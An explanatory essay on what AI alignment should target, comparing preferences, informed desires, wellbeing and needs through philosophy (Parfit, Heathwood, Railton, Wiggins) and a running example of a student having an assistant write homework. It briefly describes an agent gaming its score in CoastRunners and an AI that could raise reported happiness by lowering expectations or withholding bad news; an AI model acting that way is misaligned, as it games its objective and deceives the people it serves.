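# Preferences, needs and human motivation in aligning AI with human wellbeing

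## What does it mean to align an AI system with someone's wellbeing?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the usual wording, that systems should act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. These differ from one another and from a person's wellbeing, which is how well her life is going for her. Researchers disagree about which of them an AI system should serve, and about how much of a person's motivation a system must capture before it can serve her well.

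Suppose a student asks an AI assistant to write her homework. The assistant does it well and she is pleased, but she took the course to learn the subject, and she learned nothing from the assignment. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user has ChatGPT complete homework despite needing to gain expertise. The assistant met the ordinary standards of a software product, but whether it failed the student depends on its purpose.

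### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or wellbeing, and values.

An assistant designed to follow instructions does what the student typed. If she typed "write my essay", it writes an essay. Gabriel worries that such an assistant would take instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. Similarly, a student who asks for two thousand words on the French Revolution could get an essay of that length that no teacher would accept.

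An assistant aligned with the student's expressed intentions does what she meant, so it answers the question her teacher set, at her level and in the format the course requires. Gabriel thinks this may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. OpenAI set a similar aim in its October 29, 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, writing that its models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand human intentions and values. A better reading of the request changes little for the student, though, because she did intend to hand in an essay that she had not written.

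The next two targets concern preferences. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Revealed preferences are those people show in their choices, stated preferences are those they put into words, and informed preferences are those they would hold after full information and reflection. An assistant aimed at revealed preferences watches what the student does. Every Sunday night she pastes in the question, copies out the answer and leaves the reading unopened. Her behavior suggests that she prefers having her homework finished to doing it, so the assistant might have next week's essay ready before she asks. Her thumbs-up afterwards, a stated preference, supports the same conclusion.

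Gabriel grants that this target has practical advantages, since the data are accessible and welfare economists have studied the method extensively. But people sometimes prefer things that harm them, because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or give too little weight to the future. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how other people live. And they adapt their preferences to what they think they can get, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little. For example, a student whose schools taught her to expect nothing of herself may want only to pass.

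Aligning the assistant with informed preferences solves some of these problems. If the student knew that the June exam would cover the same material and that she would have to sit it without the assistant, she might want an explanation and comments on her own draft, and the assistant would offer them. Gabriel has two reservations. The first is that the developer must correct the observed preferences by some standard, so the method no longer relies on observation alone. The second is that, as Hume held, someone can be fully informed and reason soundly yet have any goal. The assistant would therefore still write the essay for a student who fully understood her situation but wanted only the certificate.

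If the target is a person's interests or wellbeing, the assistant does what is objectively best for her. That includes meeting her needs, which are the things she must have to avoid serious harm or to function well, whether or not she wants them. Gabriel's examples of goods that make a life go well include health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. (Some philosophers hold that wellbeing just is the satisfaction of desires, which would bring this target back towards preferences.) Giving the student a lesson instead of an essay would serve her education, but letting her decide would respect her autonomy. If she is ill and has not slept for two days, writing the essay for her may be better for her health. So an assistant with this target would not always refuse to write homework, and its designers would still have to specify how to weigh these goods against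 each other.

Finally, an assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Other people now matter too, such as the teacher who will mark the essay and the classmates who wrote their own. The assistant could decline to ghostwrite because doing so would deceive the teacher, even if the student came to no harm. Gabriel leans toward this target, since an act such as stealing can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to do it. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse.

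Developers rarely pick one item from such a list. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith direct the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. But they treat the case differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. How Claude should help the student therefore depends a good deal on whether she has mentioned why she enrolled.

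OpenAI's revised Model Spec contains a similar mixture. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and lists human agency among its other values, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values conflict in the student's case, because she wants a finished essay and giving her one would not strengthen her ability to understand.

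### Judging behaviour, and modelling the person behind it

Whichever target a developer chooses, they also need a way to tell whether a system has hit it. A system is behaviourally aligned if its actions and their effects on people meet the target, regardless of what goes on inside it. By this standard, an assistant that leaves the student able to write her own essays by June has served her education well.

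Some researchers ask for more than the behavioural standard. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that Khamassi and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak from strong alignment. In weak alignment, a model reproduces statistical patterns that point to human values. Strong alignment requires the system to understand those values, reason about people's intentions and represent the causal effects of actions. This is compatible with the behavioural standard, because a person can hold that only results count and also believe that only a system with those abilities will get good results in unfamiliar situations.

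One possible internal mechanism for aligning an AI system with someone's wellbeing is a model of that person, which can be either predictive or motivational. A predictive model forecasts what she will do, but doesn't explain why or assess whether it is good for her. A motivational model distinguishes what she is trying to achieve from the errors and impulses that also shape her behaviour. Motivation here means all the goals, drives and habits that produce her behaviour, including those she does not endorse.

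Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen by observing what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and had limited how many he ate by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts what he will eat very well, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. The paper compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert the time a sound wave takes to return into a distance, and we similarly need some psychology to infer the mental state behind a behaviour. More behavioural data will improve the predictions but will not supply that psychology.

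The difference matters in the case of the student's Sunday nights. She may want the certificate and not care about the subject, or she may want to learn but have taken on too much and panic as the deadline approaches. Both hypotheses predict that she will paste in the question next Sunday, so a purely predictive model can work without distinguishing between them, but deciding which is right is most of the problem for someone working out how to help her.

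*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) draws a related line. Forward models run from a person's preferences to her likely behaviour, and inverse models run back from behaviour to needs and desires. A recent system of the inverse kind, *MindZero* (2026), infers a user's beliefs and goals from a sequence of actions in order to offer help. It builds on Bayesian inverse planning, which scores each hypothesis about a mental state *m* by the rule

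P(*m* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *m*) × P(*m*).

A hypothesis about someone's state of mind is more credible if it was plausible beforehand and if a person in that state of mind would probably have acted as this one did. The student's pasting does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, because a student in either state of mind would probably have done it. Other evidence, such as an unfinished draft or a calendar full of other commitments, might distinguish them. People disagree about whether such evidence could ever be enough.

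### Rewards, policies and feedback

Machine-learning researchers state most of this in terms of rewards. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good it is. Researchers use the term both for what they train an AI system on and for what they take a person to want. One reward function for the student might give a point for every finished assignment, and another for every page she can write unaided. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

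Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate higher. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function that reproduces those comparisons, then train the model to produce answers that score higher. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that people make ratings of this kind on the spot, so the ratings leave out delayed and cumulative effects. For example, the student's thumbs-up on Sunday doesn't reflect how the answer will have affected them by June.

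*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Gabriel describes a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) to apply this idea by having an AI system observe people, work out what they are optimising for and then cooperate with them to get it. The known difficulty is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

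Preferences dominate the research literature. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers, gathered work that cited them and closely read 94 papers on value alignment. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample leans towards highly cited papers in the RLHF tradition, so it is better evidence about the mainstream than about the whole field.

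### Two claims that often travel together

Critics of this mainstream view tend to claim both that AI should serve people's needs or wellbeing, not their preferences (the target claim), and that a system can do so only by modelling motivation (the means claim).

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat human flourishing as a technical target alongside safety. They warn that this can become paternalistic if a system carries hidden norms and presents its nudges as benevolent, so they would let users and communities decide which goals it pursues. This qualifies their proposal, since they accept that some people may choose an assistant that simply follows instructions.

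Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue for the means claim without settling on a target. They sometimes describe the pantry's failure as a failure to learn preferences and sometimes as a failure to improve wellbeing. The distinction makes no difference in their example, because the owner himself wants to eat fewer Doritos. The student is a similar case as long as she wants to learn. Once the system has learned her considered preference, serving it is much the same as serving her wellbeing, so the two claims are hard to tell apart.

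The two claims have different implications when the student is clear-headed, well informed and wants only the certificate. A perfect model of her motives would show this. An assistant that served her preferences would then write the essay, while one that served her wellbeing might still have reason not to. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and people hold positions close to each combination.

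| | Model the person's motives | Do without a model of motives |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve preferences** | Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*: correct for psychological bias to recover what users prefer | *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024): widen what the person can do, whatever she wants |
| **Serve needs or wellbeing** | Zhao and colleagues: infer motives in order to address underlying needs | Denton and colleagues: train on evidence of long-term effects |

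Morewedge and colleagues argue that algorithms which learn from behaviour fail to reflect users' preferences when psychological biases affect their decisions, so designers need to draw on psychology. They also hope to improve social welfare, but their criticism is that algorithms get preferences wrong. An assistant built on their advice would discount the student's deadline panic, find out what she prefers when calm, and act on that preference.

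The proposal from Denton and colleagues falls in the opposite corner. They want new methods that turn evidence about people's lives over months and years into training objectives. A developer could follow several thousand students, see which assistant behaviours went with better unaided writing a year later, and train for those behaviours without modelling why each student asked for an essay. Denton and colleagues concede that long studies scale poorly and that outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours. They neither propose nor reject a motivational model, so this placement reflects their proposal more than any position they state.

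Zhao and colleagues link the two claims. Their system combines scattered observations of a user's activity to infer motives, such as that a student values learning but has too many commitments to make time for it. An assistant with that information could help her keep an afternoon free for coursework.

The remaining cell rests on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant increase empowerment directly, because it is hard to infer someone's goal when many goals are possible. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects this approach to preferences by proving that, over a long enough horizon, the empowerment objective is a lower bound on a (squared) measure of the reward the person can expect under her own reward function. Success still means that she gets what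 she wants, though the assistant never works out what that is. The proof assumes that every possible reward function is equally likely to be hers. This is a strong assumption about a student who has enrolled in a particular course, because her enrolment is evidence of what she wants.

Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. If students who like an assistant's essays write worse a year later, that counts against using their ratings as the target, but it does not show that a better assistant would need to model their motives. If students give higher ratings to an assistant that infers their motives, that gives some support to the means claim, but the ratings are stated preferences, so the result does not count against using stated preferences as the target.

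## Is getting what you want the same as living well?

How much serving someone's preferences differs from serving her wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, following *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest. According to desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

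These are theories of what is good for someone in itself. Heathwood gives the example of clean water in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. It makes people better off only through what it leads to. Proponents of all three families of theory can therefore agree that an adviser should recommend clean water but disagree about why. The theories have different implications for what would benefit someone mostly in unusual cases, so philosophers test them with many imaginary examples.

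### Feeling good

An adviser who followed hedonism would aim for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over the person's whole life. Parfit thinks hedonists need a better account of pleasure than they usually give, because quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no sensation in common. They are alike in that the person wants to be having them. On what he calls preference-hedonism, one experience is better for her than another if she prefers it, knowing what both are like. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be happy and confused, so on this view thinking clearly in torment was better for him. Preference-hedonism therefore already relies on people's desires, but only on their desires about their own experiences.

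The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would stimulate someone's brain to give her whatever experiences she liked. She could believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do things as well as feel as if we were doing them. Parfit makes a similar point. Suppose a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and they deceive him so well that he never finds out. Preference-hedonism implies that he is no worse off, since his state of mind is the same as if they had not deceived him.

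Refusing to enter the machine doesn't prove that life inside it would be worse for the person who refuses. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, plus a drug that will make you want them all. He thinks you would be better off accepting, because the new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would then have, but he says he would turn the offer down himself. People care about their friends and projects as well as their own welfare, and those attachments could explain why they would stay out of the machine. They can't explain our judgment about the deceived man's life, because he has no such choice to make.

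People who have adapted to hardship may underreport it, which is a more practical problem for an adviser. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen discusses a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widowers reported poor health far more often than widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. An adviser who relied on those answers would have sent a doctor to the widowers rather than the widows. The widows may have felt just as ill but thought it not worth mentioning. Or they may have stopped noticing their illness, in which case even an accurate report of their feelings would have been a poor guide to their health. An AI system that aimed at reported happiness could succeed by improving someone's life, but also by lowering her expectations or keeping bad news from her.

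### Goods that don't depend on wanting

An adviser who followed an objective list theory would try to get the person the things on the list. Parfit suggests that it might include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Deception, betrayal and the loss of liberty or dignity might be on the list of bad things. (Needs overlap with such lists, though a person can benefit from many things that she doesn't need.)

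The list theory can explain why deception is bad for the deceived man even if he never notices it. A desire theorist can also count the deception as bad, on the grounds that he doesn't want to be deceived. The list theorist thinks this desire is a response to something that is already bad for him.

But a person may get everything on the list and not care. Imagine an assistant that steers a man who loves westerns towards string quartets. He listens attentively for a year, comes to understand them, and would be happy never to hear one again. It is hard to say what good this did him. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2016) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's version of this thought, that whatever is good for someone must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware.

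Parfit ends by describing a composite view, without committing himself to it. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and other such goods while strongly wanting them. On this view, having these goods without wanting them has little value, and so does getting other things one wants. An adviser with this aim couldn't just impose the goods, because the person has to want them. But the adviser also couldn't count every satisfied desire as a success, and someone would still have to decide which things belong on the list of goods.

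### Getting what you want

An adviser who followed a desire theory would find out what the person wants and help her get it. Desire theories are the family closest to preference-based AI alignment, and Heathwood describes how they became prominent in economics. In 1920, A.C. Pigou believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something he could measure, so he used desires as a proxy. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated welfare as preference satisfaction itself. John Harsanyi defended this as a principle of "preference autonomy", which makes a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate test of what is good for her.

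The theory has more than convenience in its favour. It avoids the problem of the man and the string quartets, and it can explain why objective lists look plausible, since almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version:

welfare in a life = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires.

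According to desire theories of wellbeing, a person benefits only from getting what they want for its own sake. Someone who switches on the stereo to hear a band benefits from hearing the band, but gets no extra benefit from the stereo being on. On most versions of these theories, a desire is satisfied if the desired thing happens, even if the person never learns of it.

Getting what you want can be bad for you, most obviously when you want it because you are misinformed. Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Giving him the pie satisfies his desire but makes him ill.

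Another difficulty is that people can want things that have no effect on their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never sees him again or hears of it. On the unrestricted theory, which counts all of a person's desires, Parfit's life has gone better, which he finds implausible. He suggests counting only desires about one's own life, but this also gives strange results. An exile who will never hear from his children again is worse off if their lives fail because of his mistakes as a parent, but not if an avalanche kills one of them. The restriction also excludes a fan's desire that her team should win, though a win seems good for a devoted fan. One could instead count only what the person becomes aware of, but then an affair does no harm to a spouse who never learns of it.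 Heathwood concludes that the problem still has no generally accepted solution. When an assistant works from a user's preferences, some of what she wants may therefore be worth pursuing for other reasons but have nothing to do with how her own life is going.

Parfit's next case matters for any system that can create desires as well as satisfy them. He imagines offering to improve your life by addicting you to a drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection, which you can always satisfy at once, and neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful. On the simple formula, this improves your life greatly, because each morning adds a strong satisfied desire. Parfit replies that the theory should count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. You would prefer not to be an addict, so on this version of the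 theory the addiction does not improve your life.

Heathwood doubts that anyone could intensely want an injection, get it, still want it while it happens and feel no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, he thinks, the addiction is about as bad as a craving for a daily apple. His reply weakens the case against the simple formula, but it assumes that the supply never runs out and that the adviser charges nothing for it, and neither is true of a company that creates cravings in order to sell the remedy.

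Some desires are well informed and about the person's own life, but still seem a poor basis for living well. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Parfit uses the case as an objection to desire theories, since it seems the man could do better with his life. Rawls, however, defines a person's good by the plan of life she would choose with full awareness of the facts and after careful thought. He would first look for other explanations for the grass counting, such as a neurotic fear of company. But if the man really enjoys nothing else and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

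The grass counter at least had a wide range of options to choose from. In his 1982 essay *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster considers people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who concludes that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may have shaped those wants. The fox's tastes change without his noticing, which Elster distinguishes from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

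Martha Nussbaum gives real examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala, did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was just the way things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. An adviser who asked these women what they wanted and delivered it would have left most of their deprivation in place. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted too, and few people would say her new desires don't count.

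### Better-informed desires

The standard fix is to count informed preferences instead of actual ones. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive are her rational ones. The man with the allergy would probably stop wanting the pie. The women in Andhra Pradesh did want better conditions once they had the information. Jayamma already knew what the kiln paid the men, so it is less clear what further facts would have changed her mind.

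This repair creates a new problem, which Heathwood takes from James Griffin. A fully informed Griffin might love caviar, but the actual Griffin has never acquired the taste and gets nothing out of it, so giving him what his better-informed self would want for himself does not benefit him.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, answers this by imagining A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and reasons perfectly about means. He then asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Even taking into account how distasteful Lonnie finds clear fluids, Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. An informed Griffin could likewise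 see that the caviar would be wasted on his actual self.

But Heathwood points out that an ideal adviser of this kind might despise his ignorant former self and wish him ill. One could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but then the definition is circular, because it uses the idea of what is good for someone to define what is good for her. Railton accepts that people may keep cruel or trivial desires even with full information. He writes that some people may be constituted so that they need unappetising things to flourish, and he would rather call such ends immoral or philistine than deny that they can be good for anyone.

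More vivid information can also change desires that have little to do with a person's own welfare. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Denny, who is about to buy a grand piano with money that could save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate the money. Donating may be a better choice, but it isn't obviously better for Denny.

A desire theorist also has to explain why she should idealise desires at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses an argument from David Enoch, who compares idealising to charging the batteries in a watch. Charging helps the watch track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch read, we would have no such reason to charge it. So correcting someone's desires makes sense if they track an independent good, which the desire theorist denies. Sobel replies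 that the correction gives the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. We might clean someone's palate between tastings to find out which ice cream she likes best, without any view about which flavour ought to win. This seems right for ice cream, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the rest of life is similar enough.

For someone building an AI system, the worst problem is practical, because nobody can consult Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie. Railton notes that giving a person all that information may change the interests it is supposed to reveal, much as asking people about their preferences can change the answers. A system that served informed desires would have to estimate the advice of someone who doesn't exist, and the user could not easily tell a good estimate from the developer's own opinion about how she should live.

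### In defence of actual desires

Heathwood argues in his 2005 paper that most of these repairs are unnecessary. Suppose someone is thirsty and wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Drinking would make him ill and frustrate many of his other desires for days. His life would contain less satisfaction overall if he drank, so the simple theory already implies that he shouldn't. The theory also implies that quenching his thirst is good in itself, which Heathwood finds plausible. In the few minutes before the sickness starts, he is better off for having drunk.

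The same reasoning applies to someone who avoids the dentist, or who buys a gadget he can't afford after watching infomercials all night. If he no longer wants the gadget when it arrives, he doesn't benefit under Heathwood's version of the theory, which requires him to want the thing while he has it. If he can afford it and is still delighted with it, Heathwood thinks it benefited him, whatever we think of the marketing.

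He treats the grass counter differently, by distinguishing welfare from other ways of judging a life. The man's life lacks achievement and excellence, and we might not want it for anyone we love. That doesn't make him badly off, and refusing to let him count grass would probably harm him.

Heathwood's paper doesn't discuss people like Jayamma, but he says in a footnote that someone who will never be able to afford fancy dinners is probably better off keeping a taste for mashed potatoes. Deprivation can still be a loss under his theory. If better pay and promotion would have given Jayamma new desires, stronger than her old ones and mostly satisfied, she would have been better off with them even though she didn't want them beforehand. This answer is reasonable where people's lives can change, but less reassuring where an adviser could more easily produce the same amount of satisfaction by encouraging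 them to want less.

This defence therefore gives limited support to an AI system that simply does what people want now. An adviser who followed the theory would have to forecast all the later desires that a choice would satisfy or frustrate, including desires the person doesn't yet have. Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory is probably false, because of the problem of remote desires.

Heathwood also came to think that only some actual desires matter. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he separates wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to act to get it, from finding it attractive. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man whose strange state makes him turn on any radio he sees, though he has no interest in listening. The man wants the radios on in the behavioural sense, but turning them on does him no good. Choices reveal behavioural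 desires, which are easier to measure, but Heathwood remarks that ease of measurement is no sign that a theory is true. So although he defends people's actual desires against idealisation, he doesn't think their choices show which desires count.

### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues that people's preferences are evidence of what would make them better off, because people often want what is good for them and know a good deal about it. Satisfying a preference doesn't in itself make someone better off, on his view. This resembles Pigou's original use of desires as a measure of something else, though Hausman doesn't require what is measured to be a state of consciousness.

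A person's preference is good evidence of what is best for her when she is choosing with her own benefit in mind, has accurate beliefs about the options and is a competent judge of what will benefit her. The first condition fails in Heathwood's example, where you long for the last slice of pizza but tell your friend that you couldn't eat another thing, and never regret it. You preferred that your friend have the slice, but your preference is poor evidence that this was best for you. The man with the cherry allergy fails the second condition. The student who pastes in her essay question every Sunday night may fail the third, if panic about the deadline is distorting her judgement.

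On this account, a person's preference can be outweighed by other evidence, such as her health or what she says about the same decision two years later. But sometimes the preference should prevail. Someone choosing dinner knows her own tastes, eats the result and has years of practice, so an adviser would need a very good reason to overrule her. She has had much less practice at choosing a first career or a companion chatbot.

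Hausman thinks common knowledge can take us a long way in checking the evidence, even before we decide what wellbeing is. Nobody needs a theory to know that chronic pain usually makes life worse, and hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists would agree about that. This helps anyone who has to build an AI system before philosophers settle on a theory. Common knowledge is less help when goods conflict, as the student's education and her health can. The evidence also becomes less reliable if the adviser changes what a person believes or wants so that she will approve of it, because her approval is then only weak evidence that it has helped her.

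### Tasioulas's objection, and a reply

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) argues against preference maximising as a general ethics for AI. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he reads as assuming that the right act is whatever best fulfils human preferences overall. He raises several familiar objections, including that preferences may rest on false information or be adaptations to oppression, and that many are racist or sexist. He holds that ethics includes reflection on what our preferences should be, so it can't treat the ones we have as the final standard.

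He also objects to adding up people's preferences. If enough Roman spectators want to see a few Christians fed to the lions, their preferences could outweigh the Christians' preference to stay alive. No theory of wellbeing would fix this, because the problem is maximising a total. A system that maximised total happiness, or total scores on an objective list, could violate the same rights.

Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics in its place. It would include many values, such as friendship, achievement, understanding and play, which often can't be put on a single scale, so there may be no best option for an optimiser to find. It would also give weight to how a result comes about. We may not care whether a machine or a doctor diagnoses a cancer as long as the diagnosis is right, but we may care a great deal whether a machine or a fellow citizen sentences us to prison. Finally, it would treat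 wellbeing as something people take part in. A government could raise everyone's pleasure or preference satisfaction by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but on his view people would still lack the successful engagement in worthwhile activities that is central to living well.

He acknowledges that philosophers have revised preference utilitarianism to meet such difficulties, but his short essay doesn't examine the revisions. The best reply to him, which doesn't depend on them, is that people disagree about what makes a life good, and a developer who builds in one answer applies it to everyone who uses the product. Few people would object to including friendship and play, but even people who agree on what belongs in a good life will disagree about how much of it should go to work, family or God. Deferring to preferences lets each person's own answer guide the help she gets.

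Tasioulas considers a related argument from Rawls's later work, that beliefs about ethical truth should not be used as premises in political justification because people reasonably disagree about them. He cites Gabriel's search for fair principles as an attempt to apply this argument to AI. (In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also look to standards that the people affected could agree on.) Tasioulas replies that how to respect people who disagree is itself an ethical question, so nobody can avoid taking a position on ethics.

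That is correct, but someone who wants to defer can argue that adults are entitled to run their own lives, at least where the consequences fall mainly on them. She doesn't need a desire theory of wellbeing to believe this, and she can think that the grass counter is wasting his life but that an assistant should still help him find lawns. However, her argument doesn't justify adding up everyone's preferences and maximising the total. It also gives little support to a system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour and acts on them without asking, since those people have not yet given the answer the system is supposed to defer to.

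## What is a need, and how does it differ from a want?

When people want to override someone's preferences, they often say that she needs something else. A parent says that a child who wants sweets needs vegetables, and a teacher might say that a student who wants a finished essay needs to write one herself. They seem to be stating a fact and giving a reason to act at the same time. If a man with a migraine needs a painkiller, that is a fact about him and a reason for anyone who has one to offer it to him. Developers who design an AI system to meet people's needs rely on needs being both facts about people and reasons to help them.

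### Needing something for a purpose

"A needs X" is usually short for "A needs X in order to F". For example, Mary might need a hat in order to avoid sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes how the political philosopher Brian Barry used this point in 1965 to argue that a need is not in itself a reason to help. An arsonist needs a match, but that is no reason to give him one. On Barry's view, anyone deciding whether to help should consider only the purpose the help would serve.

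In *Claims of Need* (1987), the philosopher David Wiggins replies that "need" also has a sense in which the purpose, avoiding serious harm, is part of the word's meaning. In this sense, people need whatever they must have to avoid such harm. For example, people who hear that a baby needs a clean nappy don't ask what for. Wiggins later titled a paper on need *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006).

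Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "need" has two senses. "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" seem to use the word in the same way. He suggests that "needs" works like "must". Both words describe what is true in every possibility that meets some standard, and the context determines whether that standard is the election rules or Hillary's health. Fletcher adds that if the important needs are those that protect people from harm, then need is not a fundamental moral idea, because we can explain it in terms of harm. This seems right, but it barely weakens need as a practical guide, since harm is a good reason to act. It does mean that a developer can't work out what people need without some account of what harms them, and therefore some view about wellbeing.

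*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) distinguishes goal needs, such as a smoker's need for a match, from welfare needs, such as the need for a friend. The student with the homework needs an essay by Monday to pass the course, which is a goal need. She may also need to learn the subject for her life to go well, which would be a welfare need. A ghostwritten essay meets only the goal need, so she and her teacher can both be right about what she needs.

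### When a need outranks a desire

Most people think that someone who needs a thing has a better claim to it than someone who only wants it. Harry Frankfurt argues in *Necessity and Desire* (1984) that this principle fails for many needs. Someone who collects stamps for fun needs a magnifying glass, but only because of a desire that he could give up. Frankfurt calls this a free volitional need, and thinks we have no more reason to meet it than to satisfy the desire behind it. An addict's need for a drug is a constrained volitional need, because he cannot get rid of the desire. A sick person's need for medicine is non-volitional, because it doesn't depend on her desires. Going without would not harm the collector, but it would harm the addict and the patient, and Frankfurt gives special moral force only to needs like theirs.

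The addict's case suggests that aiming at needs may not stop a company from profiting by creating cravings. If an app becomes so compelling that a user cannot stop wanting it and suffers without it, she now needs it in Frankfurt's sense. One could answer that she needs relief from the craving, which treatment might provide as well as the app does. That answer seems correct, but a system would have to work out that she needs relief when what she craves is the app.

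A desire can also outweigh a need that sounds serious. The philosopher James Griffin imagines scholars who must choose between exercise equipment and an extension to their library. The equipment would serve their health, which is a need, while the library serves aims peculiar to scholars. Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on the equipment when they would rather have the library. Wiggins's distinctions help to explain why. He asks how bad the harm of going without would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, whether the need is entrenched (it can't easily change) and whether something else could substitute for the thing needed. The scholars can walk to work instead of using the equipment. Wiggins reserves moral priority for vital needs, which involve grave harm, are entrenched and have hardly any substitutes.

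### Needing without wanting

Whether a person wants something depends on her state of mind, but whether she needs it for her welfare depends on what would happen to her with it and without it. She can therefore need a vaccine she has never heard of, and a newborn baby needs nourishment before it has any aims. In Railton's example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk but needs clear fluids.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a test for this difference from the philosophy of language. Suppose a thirsty man knows that water quenches thirst but believes that H2O is a kind of rat poison. He wants water and certainly needs H2O, but it seems false that he wants H2O, though some philosophers think this appearance is misleading. What he wants depends on how he thinks of the liquid, while what he needs depends on what it does in his body. We can therefore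 replace one name for a thing with another when we say what someone needs, but not always when we say what he wants.

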